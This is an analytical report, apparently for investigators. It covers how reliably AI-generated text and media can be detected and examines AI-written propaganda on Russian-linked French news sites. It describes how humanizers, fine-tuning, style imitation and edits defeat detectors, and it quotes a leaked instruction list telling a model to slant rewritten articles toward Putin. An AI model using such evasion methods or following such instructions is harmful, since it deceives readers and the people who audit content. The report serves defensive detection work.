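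## How reliably AI-generated text, images and video can be detected

Investigators who can't see an AI company's logs often have only the published post, picture or video to work with. A detector's true positive rate is the share of AI-generated items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags by mistake. In 2026 the best text detectors do well on both measures for long English passages, provided the AI-generated ones come straight from a chatbot. But influence operations also publish short posts, translations and edited text, which are harder to detect. Some languages also have little suitable material for testing detectors.

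### How text detectors work

Many commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on human and machine texts to tell them apart. To reduce false positives, Emi and Spero (2024), of the detection company Pangram, have a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of a human text, on the same subject and of similar length, so that the classifier can't simply learn to recognise topics. They then look for human texts that the classifier still mislabels as AI-generated and retrain it on those and their mirrors. These classifiers don't produce reasons that an outsider could check, and they may fail on models or types of writing missing from their training data.

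Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the text it generates consists mostly of fairly probable words. The detector runs the suspect text through a model of its own and calculates the perplexity:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities of the words)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives each word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. At one in fifty, the perplexity is 50, and the author is more likely to be a person. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much the predictability varies within a text. Binoculars, a free tool, compares the text's perplexity with a second figure from a pair of models, because some subjects lead to unusual wording whether a person or an AI writes about them.

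People can also write predictably, especially in a foreign language with a limited vocabulary. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students, in which one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the essays as AI-generated. Detectors have improved since, but any method based on predictability can still mistake plain, formulaic human writing for AI output.

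An AI company can add a watermark to text while the model is writing it. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the "green" half. Someone with the key can then count the green words. About half the words in a human text will be green by chance. The chance that at least 20 of 30 words are green is about one in twenty, but the chance that at least 200 of 300 are green is less than one in a hundred million, so watermarks work far better on articles than on tweets.

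Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, point out that watermarking requires access to the generator, so it doesn't suit work against adversaries. An operator who runs an open-weight model has no reason to turn on a watermark. The paper also describes a method that has a model rewrite the suspect text and measures how much the text changes.

### Long passages in English

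*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), from the University of Chicago, is one of the larger independent audits of AI-text detectors. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels, and had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 percent of the AI ones. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged up to about 2 percent of the human passages. An older free detector, trained on the output of a 2019 model, wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent, so a report that a detector flagged a text means little unless it names the detector.

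Those results somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in an investigation. Each detector gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the text counts as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre after seeing which passages were AI-generated, which an investigator can't do. With those thresholds, Originality.ai missed less than 5 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4 in every genre. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 37 percent of them.

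Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products at their default settings. It used 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 4 percent overall and 10 percent of the fiction. The detectors missed 1 percent or less of the passages that three recent models wrote from a short prompt.

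When Epoch AI instead gave the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent of the pieces. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Google's Gemini imitated an author. Imitating a particular outlet or columnist is an obvious tactic for an influence operation, and this method needs no technical skill.

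A result of zero false positives also has a margin of error. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 495 independent human-written passages. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its sample is less informative than 495 independent passages would be. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 percent.

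Pangram's own figures are much lower. Its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.001 percent for news articles, or one in 100,000. To confirm that rate, an outsider would need to test the detector on around 300,000 human-written articles without a single false positive. The figure may be right, but none of these independent tests is large enough to show it.

### Short posts

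Short texts give a detector less evidence. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram still did well on passages of fewer than 50 words, though it wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of short restaurant reviews as AI-generated. Its worst result was missing 22 percent of the short news items by Claude Opus 4, but that seems to be only two items out of nine. GPTZero missed more AI-generated passages in most categories, and Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short.

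Those passages came from ordinary prompts. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) of Canada's National Research Council examined what would happen if an operator made slightly more effort. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and had models from OpenAI and Meta write tweets that took the same positions. In some cases they first fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a small set of up to 2,000 real tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

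Humans wrote half of the tweets in each test, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent. GPTZero classified 94.5 percent of the tweets correctly when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from a description of the topic. Its accuracy fell to 62 percent when GPT-4o wrote variations of human tweets, and to 49 percent when GPT-4o had been fine-tuned. Three other ready-made detectors reached at most 61 percent on the fine-tuned models. A classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained on output from the same fine-tuned GPT-4o reached only 72 percent, and an investigator would rarely have such output to train on.

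People in the same study did no better. When 250 participants judged whether tweets were written by humans or AI, they were right 61 percent of the time for the ordinary model and 54 percent for the fine-tuned one.

Dawkins and colleagues used models from 2024 and didn't test Pangram, so a newer detector might do better. But newer models can imitate people better, and a 15-word reply that thousands of people might have written contains little information for any detector to use.

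### Other languages

Many influence operations don't publish in English, and a detector that works in English may not work in other languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compared predictability-based detectors in 18 languages and found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, another free tool, largely failed outside English, especially in scripts such as Cyrillic, Arabic and Chinese. The paper attributes this to the way language models split text into fragments. They cut these scripts into smaller pieces, which makes the probabilities less stable. The paper promotes a rival method, but its explanation is plausible.

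*CEAID* (2025) studied Central European languages and reported AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. On social media posts, one existing detector scored between 0.38 and 0.55 depending on the language, which is about as good as guessing. A detector trained on several of the region's languages scored between 0.85 and 0.97. Detectors can evidently work in these languages when suitable training data is available.

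Often nobody has tested a detector in the language an influence operation uses. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a collection of labelled human texts and AI texts from 2023 models. The collection included Russian, German and Chinese but not French or Spanish, although Storm-1516 publishes in French and "Trolling Stone" used Argentine Spanish. The false positive rates Pangram reports are low in every language it lists, but its rate for Arabic Wikipedia, 0.08 percent, is five times its rate for English Wikipedia.

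### Edited, translated and disguised text

Much AI-assisted writing is partly human and partly machine-made. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers, typically about 350 words long. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, and Pangram labelled none of them as AI, while GPTZero labelled 1 percent. Of the human reviews that a model had polished only for grammar and flow, both detectors called about 3 percent fully AI-generated. But Pangram labelled 75 percent of these polished reviews "human", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5 percent "human" and most of them "mixed".

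In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for light editing. They had Gemini refine the abstracts of published papers, and Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. The main reason is probably that the instructions differed. Saha and colleagues told the model to preserve the content and structure, and discarded any review that had grown by more than a quarter. Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, which invites a rewrite. "Edited with AI" can describe either kind of editing, so a flag on a politician's speech or an activist's post may only mean that the writer asked a chatbot to improve it.

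Machine translation can also cause human writing to be flagged as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues translated human-written reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese with one tool and back into English with another. The detector Pangram labelled some of the results fully AI-generated, including 4.5 percent of those from one combination of tools. A Ukrainian refugee who writes in her own language and posts a machine translation could therefore get the same flag as a troll farm posting AI-generated text.

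Professional editing changes the scores that AI-text detectors give a document, even when the author and content stay the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 13 detectors' scores for 135,389 academic documents before and after an editing service revised their English. Some detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores, and others gave them higher ones. For seven detectors, the change was large enough to matter in practice.

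Operators also edit text to hide its origin. In two of the cases that OpenAI described in February 2026, they removed em dashes, which may fool a reader but probably does little to fool a trained classifier. When Saha and colleagues told models to polish reviews using short sentences and British spelling, without semicolons or em dashes, the detector Pangram labelled 2.4 percent of the reviews as AI, close to the 3 percent for ordinary polishing.

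"Humanizers", commercial tools that rephrase AI text to evade detection, are a bigger threat. Three studies measured how much AI text the detectors still caught afterwards:

| Study | Material and tool | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Six genres, StealthGPT | Nearly all long passages, slightly fewer short ones | About half or less in most genres |
| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews, Undetectable AI | 45% as "AI", another 48% as "mixed" | 87% |
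| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts, Undetectable AI | 2–3% | 4% |

The last two studies got completely different results with the same brand of humanizer. They used different settings, kinds of text and versions of the software, and any of these could explain the difference. An investigator doesn't know which tool an operator used, so none of these figures can serve as the detection rate for a real campaign. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, though this may not matter to a propagandist.

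### From an error rate to a verdict

In October 2026, after a writer accused the winner of the Caine Prize for African short stories of using a language model, Emily (2026) explained in *Pangram is not an oracle* what a detector's measured accuracy means for a single text. The chance that a flagged text is AI-generated depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of AI-generated items in the material tested. A false positive rate of 2 percent therefore doesn't mean that a flagged text has a 98 percent chance of being AI-generated.

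Suppose an analyst runs 10,000 posts through a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones.

| | 5% of posts are AI-generated | 1% of posts are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated posts | 500 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Human posts | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 190 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 31% |

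The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second, more than two-thirds of the people it flags wrote their own posts. In the terms used earlier for matching websites, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 2 = 45. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds that a person used AI from 1 to 99 to 45 to 99, so a flagged person still probably didn't.

A lower false positive rate makes flags much more reliable. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of human posts, it would produce about 10 false flags per 10,000 posts at the 1 percent base rate, and 90 percent of its flags would be right. A fine-tuned model makes flags less reliable. If the detector flags that model's posts no more often than human ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a flag is no evidence that a post is AI-generated.

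Detectors are therefore more useful for following up a suspicion than for searching a whole platform. If other evidence suggests that half of a network's posts are AI-generated, 98 percent of the flags in this example would be right.

Several flags on one account are better evidence than one, but a detector that mistakes someone's style for a machine's is likely to do so repeatedly. A person with 20 posts would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting three or more false flags if the mistakes were independent, and the chance is higher if they tend to repeat. Saha and colleagues raise the same concern about long papers, which Pangram scores in sections, but their data aren't enough to resolve it.

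Running a second detector has a similar limit. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero agreed with 98 percent of the human labels but only 78 percent of the AI ones, even when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI. The case for AI use is stronger when both detectors label a text as AI. But both could make the same mistake about plain or heavily edited prose, so an analyst shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if their errors were independent.

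A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays written before ChatGPT existed and found very few false positives. GPTZero's false positive rate rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. A news report that 12 percent of a campaign's posts "showed signs of AI" may have used that looser standard.

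### Measuring a whole corpus

An analyst who can't say which posts are AI-generated may still be able to estimate how many are. The flagged share consists of the AI posts that the detector caught and the human posts that it wrongly flagged. If both error rates are known, simple algebra gives the share of AI-generated posts:

Estimated share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

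In the first column of the table, the detector flagged 640 of 10,000 posts, or 6.4 percent. The estimated share of AI-generated posts is therefore (6.4 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 5 percent. With 10,000 posts, random variation would move this estimate by only about half a percentage point either way. The estimate is accurate even though 30 percent of the individual flags are wrong, because the formula subtracts the expected number of false flags without identifying them.

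All of this depends on using the right error rates for the material. Suppose humans wrote every post in a campaign, but the posts are translated slogans, on which the detector's false positive rate is 4 percent. An analyst who assumes 2 percent will report that 2.3 percent of the campaign is AI-generated. Or suppose 5 percent of the posts really are AI-generated, but the operator fine-tuned a model and the detector catches only half of them. The flagged share falls to 4.4 percent and the estimate to 2.7 percent. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around either estimate without correcting it.

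Detectors' error rates shift in practice. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, researchers set detectors to a false positive rate of 1 percent on a standard collection of human text, but measured higher rates on control collections of web pages. They counted any AI text already in those collections as a mistake by the detector, which exaggerates the false positive rate and makes their estimates of AI text too low.

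The best way to estimate a detector's false positive rate for a campaign would be to run it on human posts in the same language, on the same platform and subject, from before late 2022. The true positive rate is harder to establish, because it requires text that the operator is known to have generated with AI. Not knowing this rate also weakens comparisons between countries. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found more apparent AI use in the British parliament than in the Swedish one, but warns that AI text may be easier to detect in one of the languages.

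The estimate also depends on what counts as AI-generated. Pangram announced that 21 percent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues doubt the figure. In their tests, Pangram labeled as "AI" more than 90 percent of reviews that a model had expanded from a human reviewer's main points. Some of the ICLR reviewers may have formed their own judgments and used a chatbot to write them up. Likewise, a high estimate for a propaganda network doesn't show that a model chose the network's arguments.

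### Pictures and their disappearing flaws

From 2019, many operators got faces for their fake accounts from a website called This Person Does Not Exist. Its software could produce a convincing portrait but often got details wrong. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* lists mismatched earrings, lopsided glasses, collars that dissolved into strange shapes and backgrounds that made no sense. Journalists taught readers to look for these errors.

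The advice went out of date when operators moved to generators that make images from written descriptions, such as Midjourney and DALL-E. These could draw symmetrical glasses and put the same person in front of the Eiffel Tower or the pyramids. They made other errors, including extra fingers, garbled lettering and irregular patterns in cloth. In 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread widely even though its fence posts and windows were uneven. Developers have since fixed many of these errors. Odd hands can still expose a careless fake, but a picture without visible errors could be a photograph or the work of a newer model.

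An analyst can learn more by comparing many pictures than by examining one. DFRLab studied more than 100 accounts linked to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm that ran a campaign aimed at Americans and Canadians. Several accounts had portraits of recognisably the same invented man, with small variations. Midjourney normally produces four versions of a picture at a time, so DFRLab suggested that an analyst who finds two or three might look for the others on undiscovered accounts. Before the COP28 climate summit, accounts promoting its Emirati president also had portraits with matching poses, landmarks and mugs. Such likenesses suggest a common prompt and perhaps a common operator, though DFRLab's experiments showed that even a very simple prompt produces a similar set of women in front of monuments.

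Some AI-generated images can be recognised without a detector. Images on fake Facebook profiles that promoted a pro-Russian party in Moldova still had DALL-E's coloured mark in the corner. During protests in Kenya in 2024, accounts posted AI images of demonstrators with Russian flags. These images apparently weren't meant to look real, so proving that they were AI-generated would have added little to what Kenyans could already see.

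### Voices, video and human judgement

Automatic detectors for images, voices and video are mostly trained classifiers and, like text detectors, are less reliable on material unlike their training data. They look for faint statistical traces a generator leaves in pixels or sound. Social media platforms can erase these traces when they compress and resize files, and users can obscure them by adding music, captions and filters.

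Detectors do worse on fakes that have circulated online than on laboratory collections. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection service. Open-source detectors that had done well on older laboratory collections scored 50 percent lower on the video, 48 percent lower on the audio and 45 percent lower on the images. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic specialists. The fakes were from 2024, and generators and detectors have both changed since, but the gap is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure based only on clean files.

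Partial fakes are especially difficult to assess. In the celebrity videos of September 2026, the faces were genuine but the words were invented, so a detector that examined only the faces could have correctly found them genuine. Analysts need to test the picture and the soundtrack separately and state which they consider fake.

Ordinary people are bad at detecting AI-generated media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56 percent. Accuracy was 62 percent for audio, 57 percent for video and 53 percent for images, and none of these was reliably better than guessing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested cloned voices and found that listeners thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about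 60 percent of the time. A viewer's impression that a politician "sounds fake" is therefore very weak evidence that AI was used.

Specialists can do better by checking whether shadows and reflections are consistent, comparing the speaker's mannerisms with genuine recordings, and searching for the original footage. The search often reveals tampering without any judgement about AI, since an older copy of the same clip with different words shows that somebody altered one of them.

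### Watermarks and signed records

The two best-known provenance marks are SynthID and C2PA. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, alters pixels or sound with tiny changes that people don't notice but Google's software can find. C2PA, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, attaches a signed record to the file. The record can state which camera or program created the file and what edits followed, and the signature shows whether anyone has changed the record since.

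A signed record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms delete it when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. The file contained a C2PA record, but only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. An analyst who finds a suspicious clip on social media should therefore look for the earliest copy, which may still have its record.

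The SynthID watermark is embedded in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot, cropping and ordinary compression, though heavy editing can damage it. Its main limit is that it only identifies content from Google's models and those of other companies that adopt it, and an operator can choose a generator that adds no watermark. A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a picture is real, just as the absence of a leftover prompt is only weak evidence that a person wrote an article.

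A mark that is present can mislead too. In 2024 Meta labelled genuine photographs "Made with AI" because their owners had retouched them with software that recorded the use of an AI tool. After photographers complained, it changed the label to "AI info". Records from cameras can also be wrong. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a user got a camera to sign a picture that it hadn't taken. Even a valid signature only shows which device or company signed the file, so it can't establish whether the scene was staged.

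### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real recordings. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Thousands of people, including reporters, had been there, and videos from many angles showed the same crowd. A year later he said a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already confirmed it was real.

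A detector's result can help people deny real events. In October 2023, a free online tool labelled a photograph of a burnt body, released by the Israeli government after the Hamas attack, as AI-generated. People who doubted the atrocity circulated the result as proof. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist, examined the photograph and found no sign that it was AI-generated. The base-rate problem also applies to news photographs. If nearly all are real, many that a mediocre detector flags will be real too.

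*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who did so regained some support when people had read about the scandal in text, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was still hard to make. Viewers who now see AI videos every day may be more willing to accept such denials.

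When someone falsely denies that a recording is real, the best rebuttal is usually evidence from outside the file, such as a second recording from another phone, the original on the camera, or witnesses. People with no connection to one another filmed the Detroit crowd, so their videos were credible without a detector.

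## The French articles of Storm-1516 as a test case

In August 2026, Icard and colleagues published a study of 84 fake French news sites. They searched the articles for AI artifacts and ran statistical tests on them. Other investigators had already blamed Russia for the sites and named a likely AI model. The case involves three claims: that AI wrote the articles, that the AI belonged to a particular family of models, and that a state was behind them.

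### Propaganda compared with the press

The researchers chose the sites from the 2025 SGDSN report on Storm-1516 and from Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). They collected 2,646 articles from December 2024 to December 2025, most of them short. The sites were disappearing while the researchers worked, so the collection contains only what was still online.

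For comparison, the researchers used 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 news sources, supplied by the press group SIPA Ouest-France. Several of the researchers work for the group, and the operation had impersonated its main newspaper, so they had a stake in the findings. However, anyone can download the propaganda articles and check them.

The propaganda was vaguer, more opinionated and more negative than the press articles. On average, 11 percent of its sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32 percent in the press. One propaganda article accused President Macron's government of worsening an economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

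None of this shows that a machine wrote the articles, because people also write vague and angry propaganda. The study compared human-written news with apparently AI-written propaganda. As Icard and colleagues acknowledge, any difference could therefore come from whether a person or a machine wrote the text, or from its purpose. To separate these explanations, they would have needed French propaganda from before chatbots, such as RT France's old articles, and ordinary news that a model had rewritten.

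### The ten instructions

The most striking evidence is at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, Jeffrey Epstein's convicted accomplice. A language model had reported, point by point, how it had carried out its instructions, and the site published the report along with the article. The instructions were roughly these:

1. Extract the article from the source.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different, but keep its essence and characters.
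4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the original mentions them.
9. Write positively about Putin.
10. Don't write about people whom the original doesn't mention.

A site posing as a newspaper has no reason to publish such a list on purpose, so the list is strong evidence that a model rewrote an existing article and that someone had asked for a political slant.

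The list is less reliable as a description of the article. According to the list, the model condemned Macron and added some criticism of economic systems affecting France, but the article that follows never mentions Macron or France. It does contain doubts about Zelensky's sincerity and praise for Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision".

Icard and colleagues also use the list to explain the differences between propaganda and press. Some of the instructions match those differences only loosely. For example, they connect the ban on mentioning other media with the low share of quotations, but that share also counts quotations from ministers and witnesses. The full list appears in one article. Comments in other articles, such as a note that the original doesn't mention Macron, suggest that the operators used similar instructions there, but not that they always used all ten.

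### From 238 articles to the rest

To find more leaks, the researchers had Qwen3.6, an open-weight Chinese model, read every article and give each suspicious one a single label. It found leaks on 50 of the 84 sites.

| Type of leak | Articles | Example | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's comment on its task | 115 | A note about what the original article leaves out | Hardly any, if the comment is really there |
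| Claimed persona | 81 | An "expert with over 30 years of experience" | A boast by an invented human author |
| English fragment | 42 | "Toutef however" | Text from the page's template, or a person's mistake |

No one checked the labels against a hand-marked sample, and Icard and colleagues call the counts approximate. At least one of their examples is doubtful. They list "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email" as a possible model error, but it is the standard text of a WordPress newsletter box, and CopyCop's sites typically used WordPress. "Toutef however", which breaks off in the middle of the French word *toutefois*, is much harder to attribute to a template.

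Running the same search on the press articles would have given a rough false positive rate. If the search wrongly flagged 2 percent of articles, about 53 of the 238 leaks would be false positives. One person could read all 238 in a day or two to find out how many are.

The 238 articles with a visible leak make up 9 percent of the collection. Estimating how much of the collection is AI-written requires knowing how often an AI-written article keeps a visible leak, and nobody has measured that rate for this operation. If one in ten does, about 90 percent of the collection is AI-written, but the figure falls to 45 percent if one in five does.

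The leaks are also unevenly spread. Most of the persona claims came from one site. Without them, about 6 percent of the articles contain a leak. If every article had the same 6 percent chance, a site with the median 25 articles would have no leaks about one time in five, so roughly 18 of the 84 sites would have none. The actual number was 34. Differences in site size may explain part of the gap. Some sites may also have had a better model or an editor who removed the leaks.

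The case for the other 91 percent therefore depends on how the network worked. VIGINUM and Recorded Future both describe sites filled with AI rewrites of real news. According to documents seen by The Washington Post in 2024, John Mark Dougan told a colleague in mid-2023 that he was using AI to fill one of his American sites with translated Russian news. On other American sites in the network, Recorded Future found leaked messages about formatting the response as JSON, a format meant for software. That suggests a program published the articles automatically, which would explain why nobody deleted the comments. It would be odd for the operators to automate this work on 50 French sites and pay people to write the same kind of article on the other 34.

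Repetition is weaker evidence of AI use. After removing exact duplicates, Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10 percent of the propaganda articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of press articles. This shows that the operators recycled text, but they could have done so by copying and pasting. A model told to make each article different should, if anything, reduce the overlap.

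The inference also doesn't cover everything on the sites. According to Recorded Future, the sites published AI content in bulk to look like working news outlets, and occasionally ran a planted story. It says the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank that Germany later blamed, probably prepared the planted stories. Only six of the 35 American sites it examined had carried the network's own stories or come up on social media. A person may have written a planted story even if AI wrote everything else on the site.

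AI was therefore almost certainly used for the articles that contain a genuine comment from a model, and the evidence supports high confidence that AI produced most of the filler. It doesn't establish who wrote any particular planted story.

### The rewriting test

Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model. They used a method that Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *Raidar*, developed to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. When a language model rewrites a text, it tends to change less if the text came from a model, because it already rates such writing as good. The method measures the change as follows:

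Similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If a 1,000-character article and its 950-character rewrite are 300 edits apart, their similarity is 1 − 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.7.

The researchers had seven models rewrite every article with seven prompts, such as "Polish this text in French", and averaged the scores. This produced about 250,000 rewrites. They predicted that the suspected models would change the propaganda less than the press articles.

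| Model | Family | Suspected beforehand? | Articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | Yes | Propaganda |
| Dolphin | Llama 3 | Yes | Propaganda |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Propaganda |
| Mistral | Mistral | No | Propaganda, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr | Mistral | No | Propaganda |
| Gemma | Gemma | No | Press |
| Qwen | Qwen | No | No significant difference |

Icard and colleagues conclude that the result supports attributing the articles to the Llama 3 family and also suggests Mistral. But neither of the two obvious readings of the result supports Llama. If models change AI text less than human text, whichever model wrote it, the Llama models would have passed the test even if Mistral or ChatGPT had written the articles. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Detecting AI-generated text via machine-based rewriting*, a page promoting the method, lists one model's ability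 to detect another's output as an advantage. If instead each model changes its own writing least, the best candidate is Mistral, which nobody had suspected.

Gemma's result is a problem for the method, because a model that changes AI text less should have changed the propaganda less, and Gemma changed it more. The researchers say the result fits with Gemma's absence from the list of suspects, but something other than authorship must affect the scores. Length is one possibility, since a model may condense longer texts more heavily, and the median press article had 18 sentences while the median propaganda article had 14. Quotations are another, because a careful rewriter leaves them unchanged.

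The overall difference was also small. With about 5,000 articles, even a slight difference produces a tiny p-value, as it did here. Across the seven models, the type of article accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random propaganda article would have a higher similarity than a random press article about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This difference is far too small to classify a single article, although Mistral would do somewhat better than the average.

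In *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried a similar test on New York Times articles and imitations by six models, with little success. It distinguished human from AI text with 53 percent accuracy, while labeling every text as AI would have scored 86 percent. It named the right model 5 percent of the time, well below the 17 percent expected from guessing. Their version was crude and may not have used the right models as rewriters, so the results don't prove that the idea is hopeless. Still, the method shouldn't be trusted to name a model until it has been tested on texts of known origin.

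Icard and colleagues could run such a test with what they already have. They could give the ten instructions to each of the seven models, generate a few hundred French articles, and check whether the rewriting scores identify the model that wrote each one. The method would still miss a model outside the seven, because it can only rank the candidates it is given.

### Why Recorded Future named Llama 3

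Recorded Future had different grounds for suspecting Llama 3, an open-weight family from Meta:

- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about Western bias in AI models. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on, and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.
- In a French television interview, he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.
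- In March 2025, a website tied to him had a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface for such models.
- A leaked message on a fake American news site gave January 2023 as the date when the model's knowledge ended. Recorded Future considered Llama 3.1, for which it gives March 2023, the closest match.
- Two uncensored models, Dolphin and Lexi, were the most popular of their kind on the main download sites.

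Dougan's mention of Llama is the best of these because it is the only one that names a model family. Ollama and Open WebUI are evidence that he ran his own models, but they hardly favour Llama, since Ollama offers many others, including the copy of Qwen that Icard and colleagues downloaded. The date is weak evidence, as Recorded Future partly concedes, because models often give the wrong date when asked. Dolphin and Lexi are popular, which makes them reasonable first guesses but no more.

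Recorded Future describes the two models as "likely" to be in use in its key findings, but describes one of them as "potentially" in use in its detailed discussion. It also presents its evidence as corroborating a Washington Post finding about Llama 3, but the newspaper's article describes a server and an AI generator without naming a model.

All of this evidence concerns Dougan or an American site, so applying it to the French articles requires a further inference. gnidaproject found no clear evidence that Dougan ran the network's websites from 2025 onwards, when most of the French articles appeared, while Recorded Future thinks he very likely did. However, none of the seven IP addresses that Recorded Future lists for the French sites appears in its lists for the American sites or for a multilingual group that shared a server with Dougan's projects. The French sites could still have used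 the same AI server, because articles can be generated on one computer and hosted on another.

The evidence supports moderate confidence that Dougan used a Llama model at some point, and low confidence that Llama wrote the French articles. The rewriting test barely changes either judgment. A leaked comment on a French site naming the model that wrote it would be more useful, though such comments sometimes name the wrong model.

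### Who was behind the sites

The study of the articles can't show that Russia was responsible, because the researchers took the sites from lists of sites already identified as Russian. The ten instructions show what their author wanted, but a volunteer who admired Putin could have written them. The evidence against the Russian state comes from servers, documents and leaked messages.

VIGINUM traced CopyCop to personal websites Dougan had set up after moving to Russia, starting with one that sold computer equipment in 2017. A French site from January 2024, infosindependants.fr, shared an IP address with at least eleven others linked to him, including one that advertised his business. This match is strong evidence because the known sites at that address had one owner. By March 2025 the agency had connected at least 293 sites through their registration, configuration and use. It considers Dougan's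 role in running that infrastructure established.

The newer French sites are linked to each other in a more unusual way. Recorded Future found dozens of copies of them at addresses that joined two of the network's domain names, such as franceavanttout.fr.infosdupays.fr. Only someone who controls infosdupays.fr can create that address. A stranger could copy a rival's site this way, but is unlikely to have done it across so many sites. Clusters of the sites also shared throwaway email addresses in their registrations.

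The most detailed evidence about the sponsor is a set of more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service showed to The Washington Post. They record payments by Yury Khoroshenky, the alleged GRU officer, to Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022. In one message, Khoroshenky promised bonuses and demanded that Dougan and other journalists report within an hour that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries. After Dougan's sites had trouble reaching Western AI services in spring 2024, the GRU helped provide a new server and an AI generator.

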